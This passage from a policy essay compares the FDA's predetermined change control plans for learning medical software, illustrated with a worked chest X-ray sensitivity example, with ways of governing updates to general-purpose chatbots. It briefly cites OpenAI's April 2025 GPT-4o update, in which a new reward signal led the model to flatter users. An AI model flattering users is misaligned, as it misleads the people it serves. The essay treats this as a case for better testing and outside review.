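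All four rules also leave out many everyday harms. A model that begins to give slightly worse advice about medicines could hurt many people without causing any single catastrophe. OpenAI can still test for this, and its addenda on ChatGPT updates include such results, but that testing falls under its own launch procedures.

If a broader trigger required a full reassessment for every behavioural difference, developers would delay repairs as well as new features, and might avoid looking for differences. The bank's approach to prompt edits is more workable. It runs a light test on every edit and looks more closely where a result changes. Under the Code of Practice, signatories run lighter evaluations at set points, and OpenAI's governance framework describes a suite of automated tests for models before deployment, with slower expert testing as extra evidence. But light tests will find a behavioural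 change only if they measure behaviour as well as skill.

### Approving changes in advance: the medical-device model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced the same difficulty with medical software that learns from data. Normally a manufacturer must submit a new application before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Developers may want to retrain a model several times a year, and applying each time would leave patients with the older, less accurate version during the review.

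In December 2022, Congress gave the agency an alternative by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can include a *predetermined change control plan* in its original application, describing the changes it expects to make. If the FDA authorises the device and the plan together, the manufacturer may make those changes without applying again. The FDA's guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts.

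The first is a description of the modifications. It should list a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For each change, it should state whether every device or only some will receive it, and whether software or staff will carry it out. The device has to keep its intended use.

Next comes the modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers four matters:

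- how the manufacturer will collect training and test data and keep them separate
- how it will retrain the model
- which measurements the new version must pass, and the pass mark for each
- how it will release the update, inform users and monitor the results

The last part is an impact assessment. For each change, the manufacturer compares the device with and without it, weighs the benefits against the risks, and explains how the protocol controls those risks. The manufacturer also considers how the changes affect one another and what they do in combination. OpenAI suspected this kind of interaction in the GPT-4o update.

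Suppose a company sells software that reads chest X-rays and alerts a doctor to a possible collapsed lung. Its plan allows two changes: retraining on new images to reduce false alarms, and adding support for one more brand of X-ray machine. After either change, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for *sensitivity*, the share of collapsed lungs the software catches, must be at least 88%.

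A year later the company retrains the model and tests it on sealed images. On the machines it already supports, the new version catches 372 of 400 collapsed lungs, or 93%. The lower limit is approximately

0.93 − 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / 400) = 0.905

so the company may release it. On the new brand of machine, the version catches 46 of 50, or 92%. That looks almost as good, but with so few cases the lower limit is only about 84%, so the company can't add the new brand until it has collected more images. It can't lower the pass mark to 84% either, because changing an authorised plan generally requires the FDA's agreement. And if it wanted the software to detect pneumonia too, or wanted to sell it to patients for use at home, it would have to apply again.

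If the company released the new brand anyway, the device would no longer match its authorisation, and the FDA could treat it as unlawfully sold. The arrangement therefore has an outside approver, a written limit and a legal consequence. In return, the company can release the retrained model on the day it passes.

### Could this work for a general-purpose model?

The method would suit the bank's assistant quite well. The assistant has a fixed purpose, a ledger shows whether its figures are right, and an engineer can read the code to see what its tool can do. A plan could permit new wording about fees and a replacement model from the same supplier, as long as the rate of wrong figures stayed below a set limit. It could also rule out any change that let the assistant move money. EU law will allow something similar for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. If the provider specifies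 a change in advance and the original assessment covers it, the change won't count as a substantial modification.

A general-purpose model has no intended use narrow enough to test against. The X-ray company needs one pass mark for sensitivity, but nobody can list everything people ask a chatbot to do, and many requests, such as those for advice about a failing marriage, have no agreed right answer. A developer could instead name, say, 50 behaviours, including false medical claims, flattery and help with weapons, and promise in its plan that none will get worse by more than a stated margin. Testing the old and new versions with 2,300 prompts for each behaviour would take 230,000 replies per update, which a large developer could generate easily. The plan would still not cover behaviours nobody had thought of, or harms too rare for 2,300 prompts to detect.

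Limits on the types of changes allowed could cover part of that gap. The FDA's method restricts which changes a manufacturer may make to a device and sets the scores the changed device must reach. A plan for a chatbot might allow training on more recent text and changes to reply length, but exclude new reward signals, new tools and longer reasoning. OpenAI's April 2025 update added a reward signal, so it would have fallen outside such a plan and gone to a full review, even though nobody had written a test for flattery. The reviewers might still have missed the problem, but they would have had a reason to ask what the new signal rewarded.

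The Code of Practice has developers list the conditions that would undermine their safety argument, so a change that nobody thought to list is likely to go through unless someone notices its effects, whereas under a predetermined plan it has to wait for review. Requiring review by default is safer for a system whose behaviour engineers can't predict from its design, but it is also much slower. Developers would object that they train models by experiment and often don't know what they will want to change next month. They could partly solve this themselves by keeping a fast route for small, listed changes and accepting the delay for the rest.

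Finding someone to approve the plan would be harder than writing it. The FDA reviews the X-ray company's limits before the device goes on sale, but California does not collect plans for approval, and the EU's AI Office receives model reports without having to authorise each release. An outside assessor could do some of this work, although OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 cover models and training, not release decisions. Unless someone outside the company must agree to changes in the plan, a developer that wanted to release an update its plan excluded could revise the plan first.
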